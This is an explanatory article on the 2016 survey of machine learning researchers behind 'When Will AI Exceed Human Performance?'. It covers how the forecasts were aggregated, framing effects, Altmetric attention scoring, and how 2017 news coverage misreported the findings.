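# Media and public reception of "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?"

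## What the paper reported

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) is a research paper based on a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn from data, how soon artificial intelligence (AI) might do everything that people can do. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang of Yale University and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The five posted the paper online in May 2017, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in July 2018. Most people who have heard of the paper know it from headlines saying that AI would beat humans at everything by about 2060. That date follows from the paper, but so does 2138 for what looks like nearly the same event, and reporters could have drawn different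 stories from many of the other figures.

### The sample and the two main questions

The team invited 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. To keep the questionnaire to about 12 minutes, the team gave each person a random part of it, so the best-known forecasts come from fewer than 352 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a later survey in the same series, gives the 2016 counts as 259 responses for one of the two main questions and 97 for the other.

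The question with 259 responses concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The wording in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI) adds some conditions. Respondents had to leave aside tasks that require being human, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a robot surgeon would count even if no hospital would buy it.

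The other 97 responses were about the full automation of labor, the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than humans. This question, too, was only about feasibility.

### From three answers to one date

Half the survey's respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore gave three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a single date such as 2061.

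The team then fitted a curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers fix its shape and its scale, and the fitting picks the pair that brings the curve closest to the three points (it minimizes the sum of the squared gaps). Next came the averaging. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on up to Fₙ(t) are the n individual curves, the aggregate forecast at t years is

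F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the date in the paper is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%.

The table below illustrates this with three respondents. B's answers are the real median answers to the HLMI question, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). A and C are invented, one bullish and one sceptical.

| Respondent | 10% chance in | 50% chance in | 90% chance in | Fitted curve at 37 years |
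|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 years | 15 years | 35 years | 92% |
| B | 15 years | 40 years | 100 years | 46% |
| C | 30 years | 100 years | 230 years | 13% |
| Average | | | | 50% |

The average reaches 50% after 37 years, so a paper on these three people would report 2053. None of them named that year, and two of the three would think it badly wrong.

With the real answers, the average reached 10% at 9 years and 50% at 45 years, which is 2025 and 2061 counting from 2016. The curve gives HLMI an even chance of arriving after 2061, so "AI will beat humans at everything by 2061" overstates the forecast. The curve itself is also a little too confident. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, which leaves no room for a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

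The aggregate forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 seems to reflect a minority with very short forecasts, and is a poor guide to what the typical respondent expected. Among the people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within ten years was 1%. In the three-person example, the average similarly passes 10% in a little under nine years, almost entirely because of A's forecast.

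Other ways of averaging the forecasts give different dates. Zhang and Dafoe, two of the original five authors, and their colleagues later took the median of the fitted curves' parameters instead of the mean of the probabilities. They got 2058 from the same 2016 data, a difference of three years, which is small on this scale. Adamczewski (2024) worked through these choices using the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He advised against reducing such results to the 50% year and suggested quoting two points on the curve.

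### Two similar questions, 77 years apart

Respondents forecast full automation of labor far later than HLMI, with a 50% chance within 122 years and a 10% chance within 20. This is odd because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Grace (2017) made this point in *Some survey results!*, a blog post of 8 June 2017, and published the plain medians, which show the same gap without curve fitting.

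| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate forecast, 10% chance | 9 years (2025) | 20 years (2036) |
| Aggregate forecast, 50% chance | 45 years (2061) | 122 years (2138) |
| Median answer, 10% chance | 15 years | 50 years |
| Median answer, 50% chance | 40 years | 90 years |
| Median chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |

The most striking difference is in the last row, where the median respondent in one group gave a probability a thousand times higher than the median respondent in the other for the same date, twenty years away. Oddly, the median estimate for automating the single job of AI researcher was 50 years, ten years later than the median estimate for machines being able to do every task.

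Psychologists call this a framing effect, in which people answer differently when a question is reworded but its logical content stays nearly the same. Framing may not be the whole explanation, because the people who answered on full automation had first considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about real cases may have made them more cautious. Grace and colleagues listed other possible explanations in 2024. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without disruption. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have thought about adoption despite being told not to. The gap appeared again in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it was not an accident of a small sample,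 but its cause is still unknown.

A second wording effect appeared throughout the survey. People asked to name years for given probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while people asked to give probabilities for given years put that chance at only 30%. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which wording yields better forecasts, so they averaged the results.

This weakens the headline date considerably, because the gap between the two main answers is longer than the predicted wait for HLMI. Scott Alexander, who disclosed in his review that he was dating the lead author, wrote on his blog Slate Star Codex that the HLMI date alone was "a bit misleading", and that the size of the framing effect made it hard to believe that AI experts had a strong opinion on the matter. That seems right. The paper gave both numbers in its abstract and text, but a headline has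 room for only one of them.

### Why the paper has both 2061 and 2057

The 2018 journal version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) gives another date. It says the experts "predicted 2057", although the 45 years in the same article lead to 2061. Both figures are correct. Grace had explained a year earlier that 2057 is the plain median answer of the people who named years for given probabilities. That median was 40 years, which gives 2057 counted from 2017, when she was writing, and 2056 counted from the survey.

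The authors needed a plain median to compare their result with Walsh (2017), *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, which reported medians. Walsh polled 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics experts in January and February 2017. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the roboticists. The 2061 median matches the aggregate forecast in "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" by coincidence.

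Grace and colleagues took the closeness of 2057 to Walsh's dates as a sign that their result would hold for experts outside machine learning. They called his question "almost identical" to theirs, which overstates the similarity. Walsh asked when a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a definition he took from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. In their appendix, Grace and her co-authors described their own definition as more demanding than that one and noted that easier definitions should produce earlier dates. Walsh's experts gave slightly later dates despite the easier definition, so they were, if anything, more cautious.

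### Regions, jobs and tasks

The respondents disagreed widely about when HLMI would arrive, and the best predictor of their answers was where they had taken their first degree. In aggregate, those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The two largest national groups, China and the United States, were further apart, at 28 and 76 years. The regional groups were small (68 people for Asia, 64 for North America), and many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad to study or work. Still, the difference was statistically clear, while seniority and citation counts did not predict the answers. The overall forecast of 45 years therefore depends partly on the mix of nationalities among researchers who published at the two conferences.

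The abstract also offers six nearer dates:

- 2024: translation
- 2026: high-school essays
- 2027: truck driving
- 2031: retail sales
- 2049: a bestseller
- 2053: surgery

These dates are also the years in which the aggregate forecast reaches an even chance. The dates for truck driving, retail and surgery come from the questions on occupations, which also produced the late dates for full automation. Those for translation, essays and the bestseller come from a separate list of 32 narrower milestones, of which each respondent saw four. The bestseller date is based on 27 people's answers. Grace warned against reading the dates as a single ranking, since a narrow task such as "math research" should have a much earlier date than a similar-sounding job such as "math researcher". In the aggregate forecast, 20 of the 32 milestones had at least an even chance of being reached within ten years.

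A supplementary table in the May 2017 version could also have misled readers. It broke down the job forecasts by region, but three of its rows had the wrong labels. It showed that AI would outperform truck drivers in 31 to 46 years and surgeons in only 10 to 20, which contradicted the dates in the abstract. The journal version corrected the labels.

### Good and bad outcomes

Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, assuming it would exist. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". These add up to 80% because medians of separate answers need not sum to 100%.

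The 5% means that at least half of the researchers gave a chance of 5% or more to a class of outcomes for which extinction was the example, not that 5% of them expected extinction. Grace thought the figure especially notable, and added that it might come from people handling small probabilities badly. A reporter could fairly have led with either the 5% or the 20% for an extremely good outcome, but quoting one without the other would give a lopsided picture.

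Among respondents, 48% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it then had, and 12% wanted less. The questionnaire defined this research broadly, including policy work on spreading the benefits of AI. For a narrower question, respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system might pursue goals slightly different from ours, with very bad results. About 70% agreed that this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% considered it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field.

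### What the authors cautioned

People with strong views may be the most likely to answer a survey, so Grace and colleagues left the subject out of the invitation. They later compared respondents with 399 researchers who had not replied. The respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but neither trait predicted HLMI dates, so these differences probably had little effect on the results. Region did predict the dates, but the regional mix was about the same in both groups. The authors concluded that they could rule out only a large bias from the traits they had measured. They also acknowledged that researchers who publish at NIPS and ICML represent machine learning, not AI as a whole.

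The paper also discusses whether experts can forecast at all. It cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose predictions did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. In response, the authors point to the fairly steady pace of progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, and to the well-established finding that an average of many forecasts tends to beat a randomly chosen one. Neither point fully answers the objection. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most of the group shares or the effect of a question's wording, which moves the answer by decades. Wiblin and Harris (2018), introducing an interview in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide*, reported Grace's own view that such guesses are "only weak evidence".

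## How the story spread in 2017 and what its attention score measured

Grace and colleagues posted the paper on 24 May 2017 on arXiv, a free website where researchers share work before peer review. The first people to share it already followed the subject. Altmetric, a London company that counts online mentions of research, recorded three Reddit posts about the paper on each of the next two days, and one user wrote three of the six. The posts appeared in forums on artificial intelligence, futurology, automation, effective altruism and the control of advanced AI.

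Press coverage began about a week later, just after the authors uploaded a revised version on 30 May. Consumerist published *A Computer Will Be Better Than You At Your Job Soon* (2017) on 1 June. The British lifestyle magazine ShortList followed on 2 June with *Robots will be able to perform almost all tasks better than humans* (2017), which had "by 2060" in its headline. New Scientist and MIT Technology Review published in the same few days. A personal blog was already quoting the MIT Technology Review article on 3 June, and Elon Musk replied to New Scientist's headline on 5 June. Newsweek, Yahoo, the Daily Mail, Business Insider and outlets in Canada, India, South Africa and Finland ran the story at around the same time. The radio station LBC (2017) published a presenter's humorous blog post on 4 June, and the trade site RTInsights published *When Machines Overtake Us* on 5 June.

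Coverage then slowed. On 19 June, the BBC published a longer feature, "How long will it take for your job to be automated?", which compared the forecasts with what robots could do at the time, including folding clothes. In early July, the Future of Humanity Institute reported in its *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017) that the press had covered the survey widely, and added that expert surveys "are not necessarily accurate forecasts". In August, the blog Fanatical Futurist (2017) was still listing the dates for translation, truck driving and surgery, in much the same words as the articles of early June.

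### Reposts and rewrites

Some of this coverage was reposted from other sites. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, a list of articles about the survey, records that Business Insider reposted MIT Technology Review's piece, the OECD Forum reposted the BBC's, and Nigeria Today reposted one from the South African site 2OceansVibe. Business Insider also published its own article, by Weller and Gould (2017), which the World Economic Forum republished as *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*. The republished version repeated the article's mistaken dates for the two main forecasts, 2051 and 2136 instead of 2061 and 2138.

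Other sites reused an MIT Technology Review article, which opened by saying that AI was "changing the world and doing it at breakneck speed". The blog post *Experts predict when artificial intelligence will exceed human performance* (2017) quoted that passage on 3 June. Nearly four weeks later, Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017) opened with the same sentences, almost word for word. The main change was that it no longer said "a few pals" had helped Grace with the survey.

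New Scientist's article, "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060, say experts", had the most visible influence on other coverage. Sandle's article in Digital Journal, "By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything", reordered the headline and credited New Scientist in the text. The trade site AI Business used nearly the same headline without mentioning the magazine.

The list of dates from translation in 2024 to surgery in 2053 appears in almost all the coverage, but it is weak evidence that one article copied another, because any reporter could have read it in the paper's abstract. The year 2060 is better evidence. The abstract gives only "45 years" for the main forecast, so somebody had to add 45 to 2016 and round the result. Several reporters may have done that sum independently, but a headline that also repeats "beat us at everything" very probably goes back to New Scientist.

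### Musk's reply

On Monday 5 June, Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replied to New Scientist's tweet of its article. "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo," he wrote, adding that 2060 "would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential." (The copy of the tweet in International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?* is dated 6 June, probably because of time zones.) In a second tweet he said he hoped he was wrong.

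Musk mistakenly described 2060 as a linear extrapolation of past progress. The date came from averaging researchers' opinions, and those researchers were free to assume that progress would be exponential or would stall. Musk's own dates also conflicted with the survey less than they seemed to, because the aggregate forecast already gave high-level machine intelligence a substantial chance of arriving by 2040. Futurism's *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Beat Humans at Everything by 2030* made a similar point, noting that respondents from Asia had given a figure of 30 years, which is close to the late end of Musk's range.

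After Musk replied, news outlets covered the story again, now with his name in the headline. The headlines in Futurism and Nature World News gave only the earlier of his two dates, 2030, which Nature World News contrasted with the researchers' 2060. International Business Times reported that he gave humanity "30 Years", although his range was 13 to 23 years away; the 30 may have come from "2030". Hunter-Hart (2017), in *Elon Musk Predicts When A.I. Will Completely Surpass Humans*, compared him with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for predicting a technological "singularity". Futurism, International Business Times and Hunter-Hart also discussed Musk's plans to connect brains to computers through Neuralink, a company he had announced that spring. Only International Business Times mentioned that he hoped to be wrong.

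The same headline drew the opposite objection in REINS's *Yet another misguided prediction about AI*, a post dated 6 June on the blog of a Utrecht University research project. The post rejected both New Scientist's date and Musk's. Its author thought that computers of the present kind would never write good poems, do philosophy, give psychological advice, mourn, show compassion or understand mathematics. The author attributed AI's improvement mostly to faster computers and more plentiful data, and argued that AI would eventually reach the limits of the concepts on which current machines rest.

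The author does not say where those limits lie or how anyone would recognise them, so the post's claim is hard to test. Part of its list also falls outside the survey's scope. High-level machine intelligence concerned tasks that human workers do, which include psychological advice and mathematics but hardly mourning. The author was responding to what "the magazine" had reported and, like Musk, was disputing a headline that presented an even chance as a prediction.

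### How Altmetric calculates a score

In December 2017 the paper ranked 16th in Altmetric's Top 100, a yearly list of the most discussed research. The ranking depends on the Altmetric Attention Score, a weighted count of online mentions. The University of Adelaide's *Attention Score* lists the default weights: 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post, 3 for Wikipedia or a policy document, 1 for a tweet, and 0.25 for a post on Facebook or Reddit.

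Altmetric's own documentation, in a copy archived in January 2017, describes several adjustments to these defaults:

- News outlets belong to tiers according to their reach, so a story in a small publication earns less than one in The New York Times.
- A retweet counts for 0.85, because it is secondhand attention.
- A tweet's value also depends on how many followers the account has, how often it tweets about research and whether it seems to be promoting one journal. A hugely influential account might earn 1.1.
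- Only the first mention from each source counts, so two articles in Business Insider should score as one.

NISO's *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017), from an American standards body for libraries and publishers, gives the main counts for the paper on 15 November 2017, the day Altmetric fixed the ranking. With the default weights they produce this rough score:

| Source | Mentions | Default weight | Points |
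|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 137 | 8 | 1,096 |
| Tweets | 4,708 | 1 | 4,708 |
| Facebook posts | 24 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Total | | | 5,810 |

Blog posts would add a little more. The nine Reddit posts from 2017 on Altmetric's page for the paper would add about two points in total, a quarter of the default score for one news story.

The total of 5,810 is almost certainly too high. The top-ranked article of 2017, a study of dietary fat in *The Lancet*, scored 5,876, according to Enago's *Altmetric Identifies the Top 100 Articles for 2017*. A paper with 5,810 points would have been almost level with it, and 16th place suggests a score well below that. Retweets explain only part of the difference, since the total would still be about 5,104 even if all 4,708 tweets had been retweets.

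A tweet could add less than a full point to a paper's score. The runner-up, a paper on the mental health of PhD students, had 7,300 tweets, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Its score cannot have exceeded the winner's 5,876, so its tweets added at most 0.8 points each on average, and less once its news stories are included. A similar discount probably applied to the tweets about the AI survey, and many of the survey's 137 news stories must have come from outlets in the lower tiers.

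Outsiders cannot reproduce the calculation exactly, because it depends on Altmetric's private ratings of accounts and outlets. In the comments on an article in The Scholarly Kitchen (2017), a blog about academic publishing, an Altmetric employee called the weights "unquestionably subjective" and said the company relied on users' feedback to find out "what feels right". The Scholarly Kitchen (2021) later examined a *Nature* paper on the coronavirus and found that its published score did not match the stated weights.

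### What 16th place meant

The rank is still impressive. Price (2017), in *Rankings*, quoted Altmetric's count of 18.5 million mentions of 2.2 million pieces of research that year, or about eight each. The AI survey had nearly five thousand. However, the list on which it ranked 16th was edited. Altmetric restricts the Top 100 to original research and checks entries for spam. In 2017 it left out opinion pieces, including one by Barack Obama in *Science* that would otherwise have come first.

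The paper's high rank in the Top 100 came mainly from people sharing the story on Twitter, though many of the tweets may well have linked to news articles. Papers on the list averaged 1,650 tweets and 250 news stories, based on Pesquisa FAPESP's totals of 165,000 and 25,000. The AI survey had nearly three times the average number of tweets but only a little over half the average number of news stories. By the default weights, tweets supplied about 81% of its points. For the list as a whole, the publishing executive Kent Anderson calculated in The Scholarly Kitchen that Twitter supplied 42% and news 54%.

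The score also misses attention to coverage of a paper when that attention doesn't include a link to the paper itself. Musk's tweet, the most famous response to the survey, linked to New Scientist, so it presumably added nothing directly to the paper's Altmetric score. A story about his tweet would have counted only if it linked to the paper. One reader of The Scholarly Kitchen described an extreme case, in which *Nature*'s coverage of a *Current Biology* paper had scored almost twice as high as the paper.

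A high score also doesn't mean that people liked the paper or described it correctly. All else being equal, a link from an angry post adds as much to the score as one from an admiring post, and an article counts just as much if it gets the dates wrong. People can also share a link without opening it. Altmetric warns in its documentation that the score does not indicate an article's quality, and its parent company, Digital Science, states in the *Altmetric Top 100* that the ranking "has no bearing on the quality or impact of the research itself." Reposts make it look as though more outlets decided to cover a story than did, because Altmetric counts the first mention at each outlet, and the same text on two sites can count twice. The 137 news stories were therefore not written by 137 reporters who had each read the paper.

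The ranking then led to some further coverage. On 2 January 2018, RealKM, an online magazine about knowledge management, summarised the findings of Grace and colleagues in a series on papers from the Top 100.

AI Impacts' list has 23 entries, compared with Altmetric's 137 news stories, because the two counts served different purposes. Altmetric's software searches thousands of outlets and counts the stories it finds. AI Impacts listed coverage "that we know of", included both newspapers and blogs such as Slate Star Codex, and noted reposts under the original article's entry. The same 23 items appear in *Media* on the website of Grace, the lead author, who calls the list "abridged". It omits Consumerist, ShortList, AI Business and the three articles about Musk by Futurism, International Business Times and Hunter-Hart. It also omits The Economist, which the Centre for the Governance of AI names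 among the outlets that covered the survey.

The list is therefore much too short to measure reach, but it does show who was interested. Slator, a site for the translation industry, highlighted the forecast for translation, while India's Daily News and Analysis wrote about what the country would have to do to modernise its jobs. AI Impacts also noted that most of the articles summarised the findings, and that they often stressed details such as the gap between Asian and North American forecasts and the 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which they usually described as low.

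## How the coverage changed the findings

Most of the articles were short summaries, and several of the details they left out were already missing from the paper's abstract. Grace and colleagues wrote in the abstract that AI would outperform humans "in many activities in the next ten years" and gave six examples with dates from 2024 to 2053. They did not explain that each date marks only a 50% chance. They mentioned a 50% chance only in the next sentence, for AI outperforming humans in all tasks (in 45 years) and "automating all human jobs" (in 120 years).

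That sentence is also easy to misread because it does not explain that the two figures answer nearly the same question, or that both concern what machines could do rather than what employers would adopt. Someone who reads only the abstract will naturally conclude that machines will catch up with people first and then spend another 75 years taking their jobs. *Viewpoint*, the journal version of July 2018, gave the task dates in the same bare form, although a year of press coverage had by then shown how people read them.

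### Dates without the odds

New Scientist's headline, "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060, say experts", presented a 50% chance as a definite prediction. Other outlets did the same with the abstract's 45-year estimate. The Independent opened by reporting that experts believed AI "will be better than humans at all tasks within 45 years". Government Technology printed "in about 45 years" directly under its headline, *How soon will artificial intelligence beat humans at our own game?*

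Some coverage kept the 50% probability for one forecast and dropped it for the other. The World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) said the experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks in 45 years, but "believed all jobs would be fully automated in the next 120 years". The Community Voice, a Kansas newspaper that ran Newsweek's text, did the same. The likely cause is the abstract, which gives the "50% chance" only once for both dates, so readers can easily forget that it applies to the second. Dropping it makes the experts look sure that full automation would happen within 120 years, when the aggregate forecast gave even odds that it would take longer. AI Business attributed the 120 years to "certain respondents", but the figure came from averaging everyone's answers.

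LBC's presenter handled this better, although his piece was meant to be funny. He began by stating without qualification that AI "will be able to beat humans at everything we do", but he later gave the 50% probability and applied it to both dates.

Some outlets reported the odds in only a few words. Future Timeline's *Future milestones in AI predicted by experts* (2017) gave the 50% and both dates in its opening sentence, and later gave the response rate. According to AI Impacts, TechRepublic also attached the 50% to both dates in its closing takeaways. ScienceAlert wrote that AI would "probably" be good enough to take on most of our jobs within half a century, which is a fair reading of the HLMI forecast.

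Consumerist gave a much longer period, "the next 200 years or so". The figure may come from the paper's supplementary table, where the median respondent gave full automation a 90% chance of arriving within 200 years. If so, Consumerist reported a date that the experts were fairly confident about.

Grace and her co-authors had found out what machine learning researchers believed, but some writers also presented these opinions as discoveries about the future. *AI will outperform humans in all tasks in just 45 years* (2017), a blog post that is apparently a copy of the Daily Mail's article, says "the researchers found" that AI will outperform humans in translation and truck driving within ten years. The subtitle of InsideHook's *Machines Will Take Your Job in _____ Years* (2017) went further: "This study knows the exact moment AI will make you superfluous".

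### One event told as two

Griffin (2017) wrote in a headline on the blog Fanatical Futurist that AI would beat humans "in all tasks by 2060" and then "take all jobs by 2140". The survey does not support the plausible reading that the economy would take 80 years to adjust after the technology arrives. Respondents were told to ignore adoption in both questions, so the gap between the dates cannot be their estimate of how long adoption would take.

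Slate Star Codex was unusual in telling readers that the two questions were basically the same, but it misreported one of the paper's figures. Its review gave full automation a 20% chance of arriving by 2037, while the paper gives a 10% chance within 20 years.

### Agreement that was not there

Big Think's *Here's when machines will take your job, as predicted by A.I. gurus* called machines driving trucks by 2027 "the consensus". The word is nearly defensible for this job, because the typical respondent, whether asked for a year or a probability, gave machines an even chance of doing it within ten years.

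According to the abstract, AI will write high-school essays better than people "by 2026". AI Impacts reports that respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of doing this gave a median answer of seven years. Those asked for the chance within ten years, or by 2026, gave a median of 25%. For surgery, the first group thought a 90% chance was 50 years away, while the second put the chance within 50 years at only 50%.

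The abstract's claim about "many activities in the next ten years" has the same problem. Grace (2017), in *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, reported that the median respondent thought 16 or 28 of the 32 narrow tasks more likely than not within a decade, depending on how the question was asked. She concluded that the guesses were "not super reliable" but better than nothing.

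Reporters liked to cover one form of disagreement, the gap between Asia and North America. They mostly described it as a difference between Asian and North American researchers, as the abstract does, although the authors had grouped people by where they took their first degree. Comparing two averages also hides the disagreement within each group. The Register's coverage was more accurate. AI Impacts credits it with reporting the high variance between estimates and naming particular researchers.

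The respondents themselves underestimated how much they disagreed. Grace wrote in June 2017 that more than half guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. A reporter who called one or two of them could easily have concluded that there was a consensus.

### The Go milestone

The worst factual error in the coverage concerned the board game Go. MIT Technology Review, in text that Robotics Law Journal later copied, used Go to show that the experts were "far from infallible". It said they had predicted in 2015 that AI would be better than humans at Go by about 2027, and that Google's DeepMind had then taken two years instead of 12. Big Think credited the magazine and repeated the claim, but dated the machine's victory to 2015, the same year as the prediction. The lifestyle site InsideHook wrote that the victory "already happened last week".

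These dates refer to three different matches. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first beat a professional player in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, whom Google DeepMind describes as the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. It then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence* (Tsang, 2017) dates those games to 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. Grace and colleagues posted their paper on 24 May, between the first and second games, which probably explains why reporters connected the two stories.

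The survey, however, opened on 3 May 2016, almost two months after AlphaGo beat Lee, and the question mentioned them both. The respondents could hardly have been forecasting a first victory over a top player. The milestone was to "defeat the best Go players", but with the machine "training only on as many games" as those players had played themselves. As a guide, the questionnaire estimated that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and that Lee had played 50,000 in his life, a 2,000-fold difference. The respondents were estimating when a machine would learn Go about as efficiently as a person does, and AlphaGo's victories did not show that a machine could do so.

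The 2027 date is also wrong. In the paper, the aggregate forecast for this milestone reaches 50% after 17.6 years, or about 2034. The plain medians don't give 12 years either. The median answer was 8.5 years among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, and 25% among those asked for the chance within 20 years. It is unclear where MIT Technology Review got its number. The magazine also misdated the survey to 2015, probably because its writer took the year of the respondents' conferences for the year of the survey. The respondents had published at conferences held in July and December 2015, and the magazine gave those dates just before discussing the forecasts.

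The condition about training was part of the milestone's name, "Go (same training as human)". According to AI Impacts' list of coverage, ZDNet reported the condition correctly and explained how many more games AlphaGo had played than any human opponent. The list also includes Human Cusp, a blog about superintelligent AI, which said that AI had surpassed humans at Go much faster than researchers predicted.

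### The objection about working lives

MIT Technology Review also doubted the experts for another reason. It argued that most people's working lives last forty years, so a change further off than that will come after everyone now working has retired. Such a change, it said, cannot depend on any technology that today's experts have worked with. The magazine concluded that a forecast of 45 years was "a number to be treated with caution". Big Think repeated the argument.

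AI Impacts replied in one sentence on its list of coverage: "We do not find evidence to support this theory." It did not say what evidence it had looked for, but the survey allows a rough test. If people tend to place big changes just after their own retirement, younger researchers should give later dates than older ones. They did not, and MIT Technology Review itself reported a few paragraphs later that age made no difference to the predictions.

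The median answer from people who named a year for an even chance of HLMI was exactly 40 years away, which fits the theory. But 40 is also a round number. Because of a typing error, the people giving probabilities for HLMI saw "40 years" where the questionnaire should have said 50. They put the chance by then at 30%, so they showed no particular preference for 40 years.

The weaker version of the objection, that experts know less about technology nobody has built yet, is reasonable. It is a reason to distrust all long forecasts, and the longer ones more, but not a reason to treat 40 years as a threshold.

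### A 5% chance of disaster

Several outlets played down the median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. According to AI Impacts' summaries, the Daily Mail and the Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma treated the figure as good news, and New Scientist found it less alarming than the social changes to come. AI Business introduced it with "thankfully". LBC's presenter wrote that "computer calculations" showed "only a 5% probability" of a Terminator-style doomsday, although the figure came from researchers' guesses.

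These outlets had some reason to be cheerful, since the respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But their writers added the word "only" themselves, and a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction is not low.

Tekniikan Maailma justified its optimism by saying that any current AI can do only very specific things. This is irrelevant to the question, which asked people to assume that machines could already do every task better than human workers. Other outlets were more careful. TechRepublic listed the danger among its takeaways as something to guard against, Axios emphasised the risks, and CTV News summarised the chances of both good and bad results.

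### From "feasible" to unemployed

For the narrow tasks, the questionnaire defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could implement the task within a year "if they chose to". Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so. The questions about occupations likewise asked when a job would become "fully automatable", so these forecasts could come true without anyone losing a job.

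Much of the press wrote about job losses. LBC described shop staff "collecting their P45s", the form British employers give to departing workers, within 20 years. Some reports also changed the meaning of the forecast for truck drivers considerably. The BBC's feature, *How long will it take for your job to be automated?* (2017), kept the word "could" but wrote about machines driving on the road, while Weller and Gould of Business Insider described trucking with no human drivers left.

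| Source | What would happen by 2027 |
|---|---|
| The survey's forecast | An even chance that machines could do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply |
| Abstract by Grace and colleagues | AI will outperform humans at driving a truck |
| *How long will it take for your job to be automated?* | AI "could be driving trucks" |
| Weller and Gould | No human "behind the wheel of an 18-wheeler" |

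The last line would come true only if the machine existed, hauliers bought it, regulators allowed it, and every remaining driver stopped driving. The respondents had estimated only the first of these. According to AI Impacts, the South African site 2OceansVibe made this distinction by noting that people might keep some jobs that machines could do. Grace herself was not always so careful. She wrote of when tasks "will be Automated" in the title of her September post, although she correctly used "feasible" in its first sentence.

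### Who ran the survey, and who answered it

Readers of many articles would have concluded that the survey came from Oxford, or from Oxford and Yale. The World Economic Forum put "according to Oxford University" in its headline, and AI Business called the project a joint venture between the two universities. Both left out AI Impacts. AI Business placed Grace in Berkeley, but at a "Machine Learning Research Institute", presumably meaning the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which housed AI Impacts. LBC, RTInsights and the apparent copy of the Daily Mail's article named all three institutions.

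Crediting Oxford had some basis, since its Future of Humanity Institute supported the work and Evans was based there. But "according to Oxford University" makes the forecast sound like the university's position, when it came from 352 researchers around the world. The omission also kept readers from learning that a group devoted to the future of AI had helped write the questions.

Some coverage also exaggerated the respondents' standing. Big Think called them "the world's best artificial intelligence experts", and LBC called them "all leaders in their field". It is fair to call them experts because the two conferences are selective, but not to call them all leaders, since the team invited authors of every seniority.

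### Which changes mislead

Rounding 2061 to 2060, or 122 years to 120, did no harm. Even Business Insider's ten-year mistake in the HLMI date is small compared with the 36 years between the forecast's 10% and 50% points. Describing HLMI as AI that beats humans "at everything" is imprecise but acceptable in a headline.

Leaving out the 50% probability is more serious, because readers will treat the date as a deadline and conclude that the experts were wrong if it passes. A headline can omit the figure if the article gives it early, as some did. Changing "feasible" to a claim that AI will take jobs is more misleading, since it replaces a forecast about technology with one about employment that nobody in the survey had made. The two-stage story does the same, and also presents an inconsistency in the answers as a considered timetable.

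The Go story was false, and it gave readers a bad reason to think the experts' other dates were too late. Grace and her co-authors could have prevented some of the other errors by adding "with 50% probability" and "feasible" to their abstract. They could have done little about the Go error, because the condition that the coverage left out was already in the milestone's name.

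## How books, policy papers and timeline debates used the paper

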